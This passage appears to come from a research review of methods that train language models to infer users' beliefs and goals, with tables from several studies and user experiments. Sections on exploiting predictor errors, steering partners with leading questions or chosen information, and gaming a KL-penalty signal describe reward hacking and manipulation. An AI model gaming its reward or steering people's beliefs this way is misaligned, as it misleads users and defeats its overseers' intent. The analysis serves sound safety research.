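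The formula has loopholes, however. If the model could list "setting the table" twice, with a probability of 0.5 each time, it would score −2.12, higher than the honest answer, so an implementation has to prevent duplicates. Zhang and colleagues discuss another loophole, proposing a goal that includes every item in the home. Almost any action fits such a goal, but the goal is implausible, so its low P(m) reduces the score.

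The measure of success is speedup, which is the time the person needs alone divided by the time with help, minus 1. The table shows the effect of removing parts of the method from Qwen3-4B in the household task.

| Version | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.3% |
| Full method | 19.1% |
| Without the plausibility term | 17.0% |
| With one goal instead of several | 10.3% |
| Without the entropy term | 5.2% |

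Removing the protection against implausible goals reduced performance by only 2.1 points, while removing the entropy term reduced it by 13.9, so overconfidence did much more damage in this task than implausible goals did.

The result also held when twelve people carried out four household tasks. The trained model gave them a speedup of 19.7% (standard error 6.3 points), compared with 2.6% for the untrained model. This is good evidence that rewarding inference can help, because the reward did not include the time saved. A separate grid-world result is less convincing because only the trained models' prompt explained which object the simulated person would pick up first. Those models reached speedups of 23.0% and 24.5%, while much larger untrained models achieved almost none.

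MindZero doesn't model what people think about each other's beliefs. It could infer which meadow the MapTask follower was heading for, but it could not represent the follower's false belief that the giver meant the same one.

### Rewarding beliefs and solutions together

A user's request may rest on a false belief. In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a programmer who sees an error message, concludes that a software package is missing and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. Reinstalling the package would follow the request but would not fix the error.

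Ruan and colleagues had annotators read 100 long conversations between real programmers and coding agents. In 47 of them, the user's instruction was incomplete or incorrect. The agent followed the instruction literally in 22 of the 47, and recognised the problem and acted on it in only nine. In the other 16, it asked for clarification but stayed within the user's mistaken view of the task. Asking a clarifying question therefore does not always correct the misunderstanding, and a measure that counts questions would overrate the agent in those 16 conversations.

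To train a model on such cases, the researchers generated 6,522 examples in which the user's belief and the real situation differ. The model writes down the user's belief and a profile of the user, such as their expertise and preferences, before it proposes a solution. Its reward is

r = 0.1 × format + 0.25 × belief + 0.25 × profile + 0.4 × solution

Accuracy about the user's belief and profile counts for half of the reward, the solution for 40%, and format for the remaining 10%. Suppose one response scores 0.9 on both belief and profile but only 0.2 on the solution, while another scores 0.4 on both belief and profile and 0.8 on the solution. If both have the right format, the first earns 0.63 and the second earns 0.62, so training slightly favors the response that models the user more accurately, even though its solution is much worse.

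The table shows scores out of 100 for Qwen3-8B before and after training, when the model could read ten turns of conversation.

| Domain | Belief | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| User preferences | 31.9 → 41.9 | 47.5 → 58.3 |
| Software | 41.3 → 49.4 | 25.7 → 33.7 |
| Education | 23.8 → 37.8 | 28.5 → 38.7 |
| Culture | 40.9 → 52.4 | 24.8 → 33.8 |

The training data contained no examples from the culture domain, so the gains there suggest that the model learned something more general than the habits of particular users. But the comparison was only between a trained model and an untrained one, so it can't show which part of the reward helped. Training on the solution score alone might have worked just as well, since some models have little room to improve at recognising mental states. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters'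 mental states 99.4% of the time on one test but predicted their resulting behaviour only 28.9% of the time.

Ruan and colleagues have better evidence that models can use beliefs they have inferred. GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score was 37.5 when they prompted it to infer the user's belief and profile and apply them, compared with 26.0 when they only prompted it to reason step by step. Giving models the correct belief or profile also generally helped, while information taken from another user's case lowered average scores. However, the user is mistaken in every test case, so a prompt to examine the user's beliefs directs the model to the problem, and a model would not lose marks for doubting every user.

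### Selecting mental states by how the conversation goes

In *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) keep an inferred mental state if the simulated conversation that follows goes well, without checking whether the inference is accurate. Their system, ToMAgent, learns from social scenarios in which two agents have private goals. In one scenario, two friends are camping in the cold with a single blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep.

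The model reads up to four turns of a conversation and writes two descriptions of the mental states involved, then two possible replies for each description. The researchers simulate up to four more turns after each of the four replies, with another language model as the partner. Gemini-Flash then scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. The researchers keep the descriptions and replies for which the two agents' scores average at least 9, or the best candidate if none reaches 9. They then use supervised training to teach the model to write the selected descriptions and replies.

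A description can pass this test and still be completely wrong. Suppose the model describes its friend as angry when the friend is only cold, and offers to take turns with the blanket. If the friend accepts and both goals score 9, the false description becomes a training example. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this and define a useful mental state as one that helps an agent reason about its partner and advance its goals.

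The models were tested on Sotopia, a benchmark of simulated social situations. In the main test, two copies of the same model talk to each other and GPT-5-mini scores the conversation. The goal scores are for the 14 hardest scenarios, averaged over both agents.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.96 | 5.26 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, but writes mental states first | 5.27 | 5.86 | 4.80 |
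| Trained on replies only | 5.23 | 5.70 | 4.85 |
| Trained on mental states only | 5.42 | 6.30 | 5.06 |
| ToMAgent, trained on both | 5.88 | 6.32 | 5.68 |

ToMAgent scores highest with all three models, and writing about mental states helps even without training. But writing about them also lets a model reason more before it replies. None of these versions writes a general plan of similar length instead, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from thinking about the partner.

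The advantage also shrinks when the partner isn't another copy of ToMAgent. In the main test, the 7-billion-parameter version scores 0.46 points higher than the untrained model that writes mental states. With untrained partners, its lead in the two agents' average score falls to between 0.03 and 0.29. The 3-billion-parameter version does worse than the untrained model at achieving its own goals with two of the four partners. Some of ToMAgent's success may therefore come from two similar models learning to cooperate, which is also a concern with the trained collaborators in the Colorado State experiments.

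### Exploiting errors in the predictor

A policy trained on a predictor's output will learn to produce whatever the predictor scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Suppose a clear hint leads players to make the intended check 80% of the time, and the player model correctly predicts this rate. For an oddly worded line, the player model predicts the check 95% of the time, but real players make it only 40% of the time. The odd line gets an average reward of 0.95 and the clear hint gets 0.80, so the policy learns to write odd lines.

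The player model's 71% accuracy gives limited reassurance, because it measures predictions of reactions to lines that human Dungeon Masters wrote. Training moves the policy away from those lines and towards ones that the player model scores highly, where its errors matter most. A KL penalty would limit this drift, and Zhou and colleagues propose one as a possible remedy for the loss of fluency. Human raters also expected more players to take the intended action, so exploitation of the player model's errors doesn't explain the whole gain.

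MindZero and ToMAgent have similar weaknesses. MindZero depends on another system's estimate of how people with a given goal would act, so it can learn that system's errors about people. ToMAgent depends on a simulated partner and a language model's score. Hwang and colleagues argue that training directly for replies that achieve goals differs from training on mental states and could lead to reward hacking. But they use the same goal scores to select the mental states, so a flaw in the scoring would affect those too. ToMAgent beat the untrained models according to four different judges, so the gain is unlikely to come from one judge's quirks.

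### Steering the partner instead of repairing the misunderstanding

Even a perfect predictor wouldn't solve the problem if the reward is for the wrong reaction. Suppose the MapTask giver is rewarded whenever the follower is likely to say they understand. The giver could ask, "You've got the vast meadow, haven't you?" and get a "yes" 95% of the time. Asking what is just below the meadow would reveal the mistake, but would get an immediate "yes" only 40% of the time. A model trained on this reward would learn to ask the leading question, and the follower would keep drawing the wrong route with more confidence.

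The Dungeons & Dragons reward carries this risk by design, since the model receives it for getting another person to do what the model intends. That is harmless in a game where guiding players is the Dungeon Master's job. In a shop or a political campaign, the same reward would teach a model to find whatever makes people comply. Hwang and colleagues also warn that better models of other minds could help with scams and political persuasion. ToMAgent's scoring offers some protection, because a conversation that scores 10 for the agent and 0 for the partner averages only 5, but it wouldn't penalize a lie that left both satisfied.

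A model can also steer beliefs without persuasive language. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether language models can give simulated characters particular beliefs by choosing which rooms the characters enter, and therefore what they see. An assistant has similar control when it decides which search results or files to show a user.

Rewarding accuracy avoids this problem if the model can't influence the behaviour it is explaining. During training, MindZero only interprets actions that have already happened, so it can't make the person easier to read. If it earned the same reward while talking to the person, it could raise its score by pushing them towards a simple, predictable goal. Rewarding accuracy on fixed records therefore looks much safer than rewarding either a partner's predicted reaction or accuracy in a live conversation.

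### Whether control signals are safer

A model has less incentive to change the estimate when it is a control signal than when it is the reward, because the model is rewarded for changing the estimate only if that also improves the final reward. FAR is an intermediate case, since it adds friction to the reward alongside the task score. But whether a control signal is beneficial still depends on the final reward. For example, an assistant rewarded for sales could use an accurate estimate of a customer's doubts to decide when to change the subject.

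Models can also exploit a control signal indirectly. FTR's KL penalty is smaller where the estimated risk is higher. With the MapTask weights, the penalty for a KL divergence of 0.5 from the base model is about 0.48 when the follower accepts a landmark that is identical on both maps, but only about 0.20 at the silent divergence. If training used live conversations and gave credit for later turns, a model could reduce its penalties by making the conversation ambiguous. Training on recorded dialogue prevents this.

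A gate can favor replies that a predictor mistakenly scores highly, even if the model is never trained on the predictor's output. If a system writes 20 candidate replies and shows the one with the highest score, and 5% of replies get mistakenly high scores, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 does. CToM's gate is less exposed to this problem because it considers only a few drafts. However, CToM's outcome reward also updates its predicted replies, so training to increase that reward may still distort its estimate.

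The argument for a control signal also assumes an outside score worth maximising, which many conversations don't have. A person who talks through a difficult decision may not know for months whether the conversation helped, so an accurate inference about what they want may be the best training target available. MindZero's results make this a serious option, at least for goals that people reveal through their actions.

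None of these four experiments tests the same estimate both as a control signal and as a reward. MapTask would suit such a comparison. Researchers could freeze one estimator of whether two speakers mean the same landmark, then train three copies of a model in live conversations. The first would be rewarded for estimated agreement. The second would be rewarded only for the accuracy of the finished route, with the estimate setting its KL penalty. The third would have the same route reward but no estimate. Researchers would then test all three with new partners on unfamiliar maps. They would also measure the estimator's accuracy on each copy's conversations before and after training. If models learn to exploit an estimate mainly when it is the reward, the estimator's accuracy should fall most for the copy rewarded for agreement.

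## Interactive evaluations and studies with people

Every proposal to train on belief estimates assumes that a model that understands its partner's mind better will be a better partner. Recorded dialogue and simulated users provide only an indirect test of this assumption. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether four methods meant to raise theory-of-mind test scores also help in conversation.

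### Four ways to raise a test score

The usual theory-of-mind test is a short story followed by a question about what a character thinks. Gong and colleagues applied four theory-of-mind methods to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. Two change only the prompt. Foresee and Reflect (FaR) has the model work out what the user wants to achieve and might ask next, then cover this in its reply. Perspective Taking (PT) has it judge what the user knows and what they still need to know, then fit the reply to them. The other two, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL), train the model on stories rewritten so that the main character is "I". The researchers could not use RL on GPT-4o.

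Some of the gains on story tests were small. On a set of 1,200 questions, FaR, PT and SFT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49.0% to between 50.7% and 52.0%, and Llama's from 33.5% to between 37.5% and 38.8%. On a second set, PT slightly lowered both models' accuracy, while RL had a much bigger effect, raising Llama's from 60.5% to 80.6%. If skill with stories carries over to conversation, the RL version of Llama ought to do better in conversation too.

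### Maths, code and documents

Gong and colleagues call a task goal-oriented if it has a measurable result. ChatBench, one of their two benchmarks for such tasks, turns exam questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning into conversations with a simulated user. The table shows each base model's overall score out of 100 and how much each method changed it.

| Version | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
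| Base model | 83.18 | 71.38 |
| FaR | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| PT | −0.55 | −1.53 |
| SFT | +0.13 | −1.76 |
| RL | not tested | −0.57 |

None of these changes is statistically significant. In the individual subjects, the only significant change is a 6.55-point drop in physics for Llama with SFT. This may well be due to chance, because 35 comparisons at the 5% level would produce one or two such drops even if the methods had no effect. In moral reasoning, the subject where theory of mind seems most relevant, GPT-4o improved by 2.6 to 4.3 points, but these gains are not significant either. Three of the four Llama versions got worse at it.

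The other benchmark, CollabLLM, has 100 coding tasks and 100 document-editing tasks, again with a simulated user. No method produced a significant gain. Llama with SFT lost about 4 percentage points in coding, or about four tasks.

These results provide little evidence about tasks like MapTask, where the partner has information that the model needs, because the answer to a maths question doesn't depend on who asks it. Gong and colleagues also didn't include people in the goal-oriented tests, arguing that simulations of such tasks already match real interactions. That is doubtful, since Suh and colleagues found that the benefit of practising with a role-playing user disappeared when people replaced that user.

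### Supportive conversation

Theory of mind should matter more when someone is upset. Two further benchmarks, with 300 conversations each, cover mental health counselling and everyday emotional support. They score replies on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and ethics. The base models score between 7.36 and 7.45 overall, and the table shows the changes from those scores.

| Version | Overall: counselling | Overall: support | Safety: counselling | Safety: support | Ethics: counselling | Ethics: support |
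|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FaR | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, PT | +0.21 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o, SFT | +0.03 | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.14 |
| Llama, FaR | +0.02 | +0.05 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.13 | +0.14 |
| Llama, PT | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.16 |
| Llama, SFT | −0.01 | −0.06 | +0.16 | −0.11 | −0.27 | −0.16 |
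| Llama, RL | +0.01 | −0.06 | +0.08 | −0.12 | −0.35 | −0.40 |

GPT-4o improved a little with every method, and most of its overall gains are significant. Llama improved clearly only with PT. Gong and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can make safety and ethics worse, but their scores support this more strongly for ethics than for safety. Both fine-tuned versions of Llama scored significantly lower on ethics in both benchmarks. On safety, they scored significantly lower in emotional support but slightly higher in counselling. GPT-4o's ethics scores rose after fine-tuning on the same kind of stories, so the stories alone can't explain Llama's losses.

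The RL version gained 20 points on a story test and had the highest listening scores of any Llama version, but it also had the largest ethics losses of all. A model can therefore seem more attentive while giving less responsible replies.

It is also unclear whether the gains from prompting came from reasoning about the user's mental state. The FaR prompt includes an instruction to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could raise an empathy score without any inference about the user. A prompt with only that instruction would have been a useful control.

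### What 100 participants preferred

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that finds participants for research. Half compared versions of GPT-4o and the other half versions of Llama. Each person picked a problem they could relate to, such as a breakup or trouble sleeping, and discussed it for three rounds. In each round they ranked anonymous replies, one from each version, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

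| Version | GPT-4o: average rank | GPT-4o: ranked first | Llama: average rank | Llama: ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT | 2.43 | 26.5% | 2.88 | 23.2% |
| FaR | 2.48 | 29.1% | 2.97 | 23.8% |
| SFT | 2.56 | 22.5% | 2.98 | 22.5% |
| RL | not tested | not tested | 3.08 | 11.3% |
| Base model | 2.53 | 21.9% | 3.09 | 19.2% |

Random ranking would give average ranks of 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.0 for Llama, so the observed averages are very close to chance. The differences are not significant (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94). Kendall's W, which measures agreement between people's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. The study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a W of 0.10, so a strong shared preference is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a weak one.

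People ranked the RL version of Llama first less often than any other version, even though it had gained 20 points on a story test. It came first in about 17 of 150 rounds, when chance would give 30, a gap that the average ranks don't show. Each person made three choices, so this is weaker evidence than 150 separate people would provide.

The design would probably miss some of the benefits of theory of mind. People ranked each reply as soon as they saw it, so a good clarifying question got no credit for the better advice it might have led to. They answered the question only if they had ranked it first. Because the top-ranked version could change every round, most participants probably never had a full conversation with a single version.

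Participants' comments are more informative than their rankings. Some complained that the models "just jump into solutions" and wanted them to "ask questions like a computer tech would". Others were tired of advice they had already tried, or thought it was "overkill" to suggest a crisis line because someone felt down. Some liked sympathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and preferred a short list of things to do.

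None of the four methods teaches a model to ask the user questions. The FaR and PT prompts tell the model to address possible misunderstandings by adding explanations to its reply. For example, when a user mentioned taking photos at an art gallery, models given these prompts guessed what the user might want to know.

The study's results therefore cast doubt on an assumption behind belief-based training, but the study did not test the training itself. None of its methods used an estimate of the user's beliefs to decide when to intervene, choose preference pairs or set a KL penalty. Answering questions about a story is a different skill from estimating what the person in the conversation believes, and even a good estimate may not change what a model does, as Riemer and colleagues showed with Rock, Paper, Scissors. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose an estimator by its score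 on story tests.

### Sharing a kitchen with an agent

An earlier experiment did use an explicit estimate of the partner in a live task. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people play a cooking game with an agent built on GPT-4o mini. The two players worked in a cramped kitchen, making three kinds of burger under a time limit. The burgers shared ingredients, so a player who saw their partner fetch bread couldn't tell which order it was for.

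Every 75 time steps, the agent's theory-of-mind module wrote a short description of the player's habits and plans, such as a preference for urgent orders. The agent used this to adjust its strategy and messages. The module used only prompting, with no training. Each participant played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which was which. The researchers divided the participants into four groups by who could send messages. Of the 80 participants, 68 provided usable data.

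The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.75 | 165.00 |
| Agent only | 168.53 | 169.71 |
| Person only | 175.59 | 168.53 |
| Neither | 177.22 | 180.83 |

Averaged over all 68 people, the module changed the score by about −0.2 points, which is effectively zero. Using best scores may hide some benefit, because a partner who prevents disasters would mainly improve a team's worst games.

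In an earlier test with a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. This difference may be due to chance, because each version played only ten games and the reported spread implies a standard error of about 12.5 points on the difference of 20.5. Zhang and colleagues treat the result as conclusive, which makes it look like another gain that disappeared when the agent worked with people.

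People agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when the module was on (p < 0.001), although the effect was fairly small, at about a third of a standard deviation. Many judged this by whether the agent's actions complemented their own. An agent can therefore make people feel understood without helping the team score more, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

Messaging didn't help either. Teams did best when neither player could send messages and worst when both could. Most people who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and many said that messages added to their workload. The interface was part of the problem, since players steered with the keyboard and had to reach for the mouse to send a message.

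### The missing experiment

A limited search found no study in which people talked with an agent trained on friction scores or estimates of their beliefs, though one may exist. MindZero comes close, but the twelve people in its household test never talked to the assistant. The raters of the Dungeons & Dragons system judged single lines and never played with it. Zeng and colleagues tested Collaborative Theory of Mind only with a simulated user.

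This gap matters because such an agent is most likely to fail by bothering people. Zhu and colleagues warn that systematic errors in the belief estimates could penalise conversations that are going well or encourage redundant questions. Researchers can count those questions in a test on recorded dialogue, but they can't measure how people respond to them.

### What an interruption costs

FPO subtracts a penalty for each intervention, so it needs a way to calculate that penalty. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) use the number of tokens the user writes plus half the number the agent writes, because reading is usually faster than writing. They applied this measure to over 200 sessions in which people worked with a language model on travel plans, data tables, literature reviews or charts.

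Travel plans in the top quality group took between 854 and 60,324 weighted tokens, a roughly 70-fold range. More interaction correlated with better literature reviews (0.55) but with worse charts (−0.48). A fixed penalty on effort, like the one in Collaborative Theory of Mind, could therefore discourage useful discussion in one task and fail to discourage unproductive discussion in another.

People's reports of how they felt are inconclusive. In the first three tasks, among sessions of similar quality, people were less satisfied with those that used more tokens. But people who made charts were more confident in their results when the session had used more tokens. Tokens are also a poor measure of interruption, because a four-word question adds very few even when it comes at a bad moment.

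Imai and colleagues also conclude that agents should ask their questions early. They ranked sessions by quality minus cost and compared the top and bottom quarters. The agent asked a probing question in 44% of its turns in the top quarter and 27% in the bottom quarter, but both groups averaged 1.81 questions per session. The top sessions were shorter, partly because the ranking rewards low cost, so the same number of questions made up a larger share of the turns. The figures for the start of each session have a similar problem, because the "start" was the first 30% of the session, which is fewer turns in a short one. Early questions may well help, but this comparison is weak evidence that they do, and Imai and colleagues call for experiments that prompt or train agents to ask early.

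### When a question makes people less careful

In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before it answered. The researchers used language models to generate the questions and replies in advance, then selected and checked them, so the experiment used no belief estimate or friction score.

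Each decision came with three firm requirements, and two of the three replies each person saw broke one of them. For example, a person needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves, they say yes, and it recommends a self-install lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

When asked questions, people felt better understood (5.4 against 4.9 on a seven-point scale) and were more satisfied, and only 17% agreed that answering took extra effort. They also made fewer requests to change a reply for reasons of taste, so the questions worked as intended. But they spent less time reading the replies, 55 seconds on average against 81, and accepted more of them unchanged.

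| Reply | Accepted without questions | Accepted after questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke a requirement | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by about the same amount for good and bad replies, so people became more willing to accept replies but no better at telling good ones from bad. Among those who had answered questions, 60% accepted a reply with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% accepted one with a mistake elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes the topic feel settled. They also note that the replies matched people's stated preferences on those topics, which may have made the replies look right, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

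The follower's question about the vast meadow may likewise have made the matter seem settled. A question that fails to expose a misunderstanding can leave people worse off than no question, because they stop looking for the problem.

FPO's rule for when to ask doesn't explicitly account for this. Suppose 30% of an assistant's replies contain a mistake, and people accept mistaken replies at the rates in the table. Without questions, people would accept a mistake in 0.30 × 0.39 = 11.7% of cases. If asking cuts the share of mistaken replies to 25%, that rises to 0.25 × 0.52 = 13%. At these rates, questions have to remove at least a quarter of the mistakes to avoid increasing the number people accept.

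Those rates come from hypothetical decisions, and people might check more carefully when their own money is at stake. The questions were also unusually good, because the researchers picked the best 18 of 54 candidates. Each question offered two options, and the answers visibly shaped the reply. Participants were not in a hurry, unlike the players in the kitchen, who had to serve burgers. People probably welcome a question when it is quick to answer, clearly affects what happens next and doesn't interrupt anything urgent, but neither study varied these conditions. Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of its reply that it has asked about, since people are least likely to check those parts themselves.
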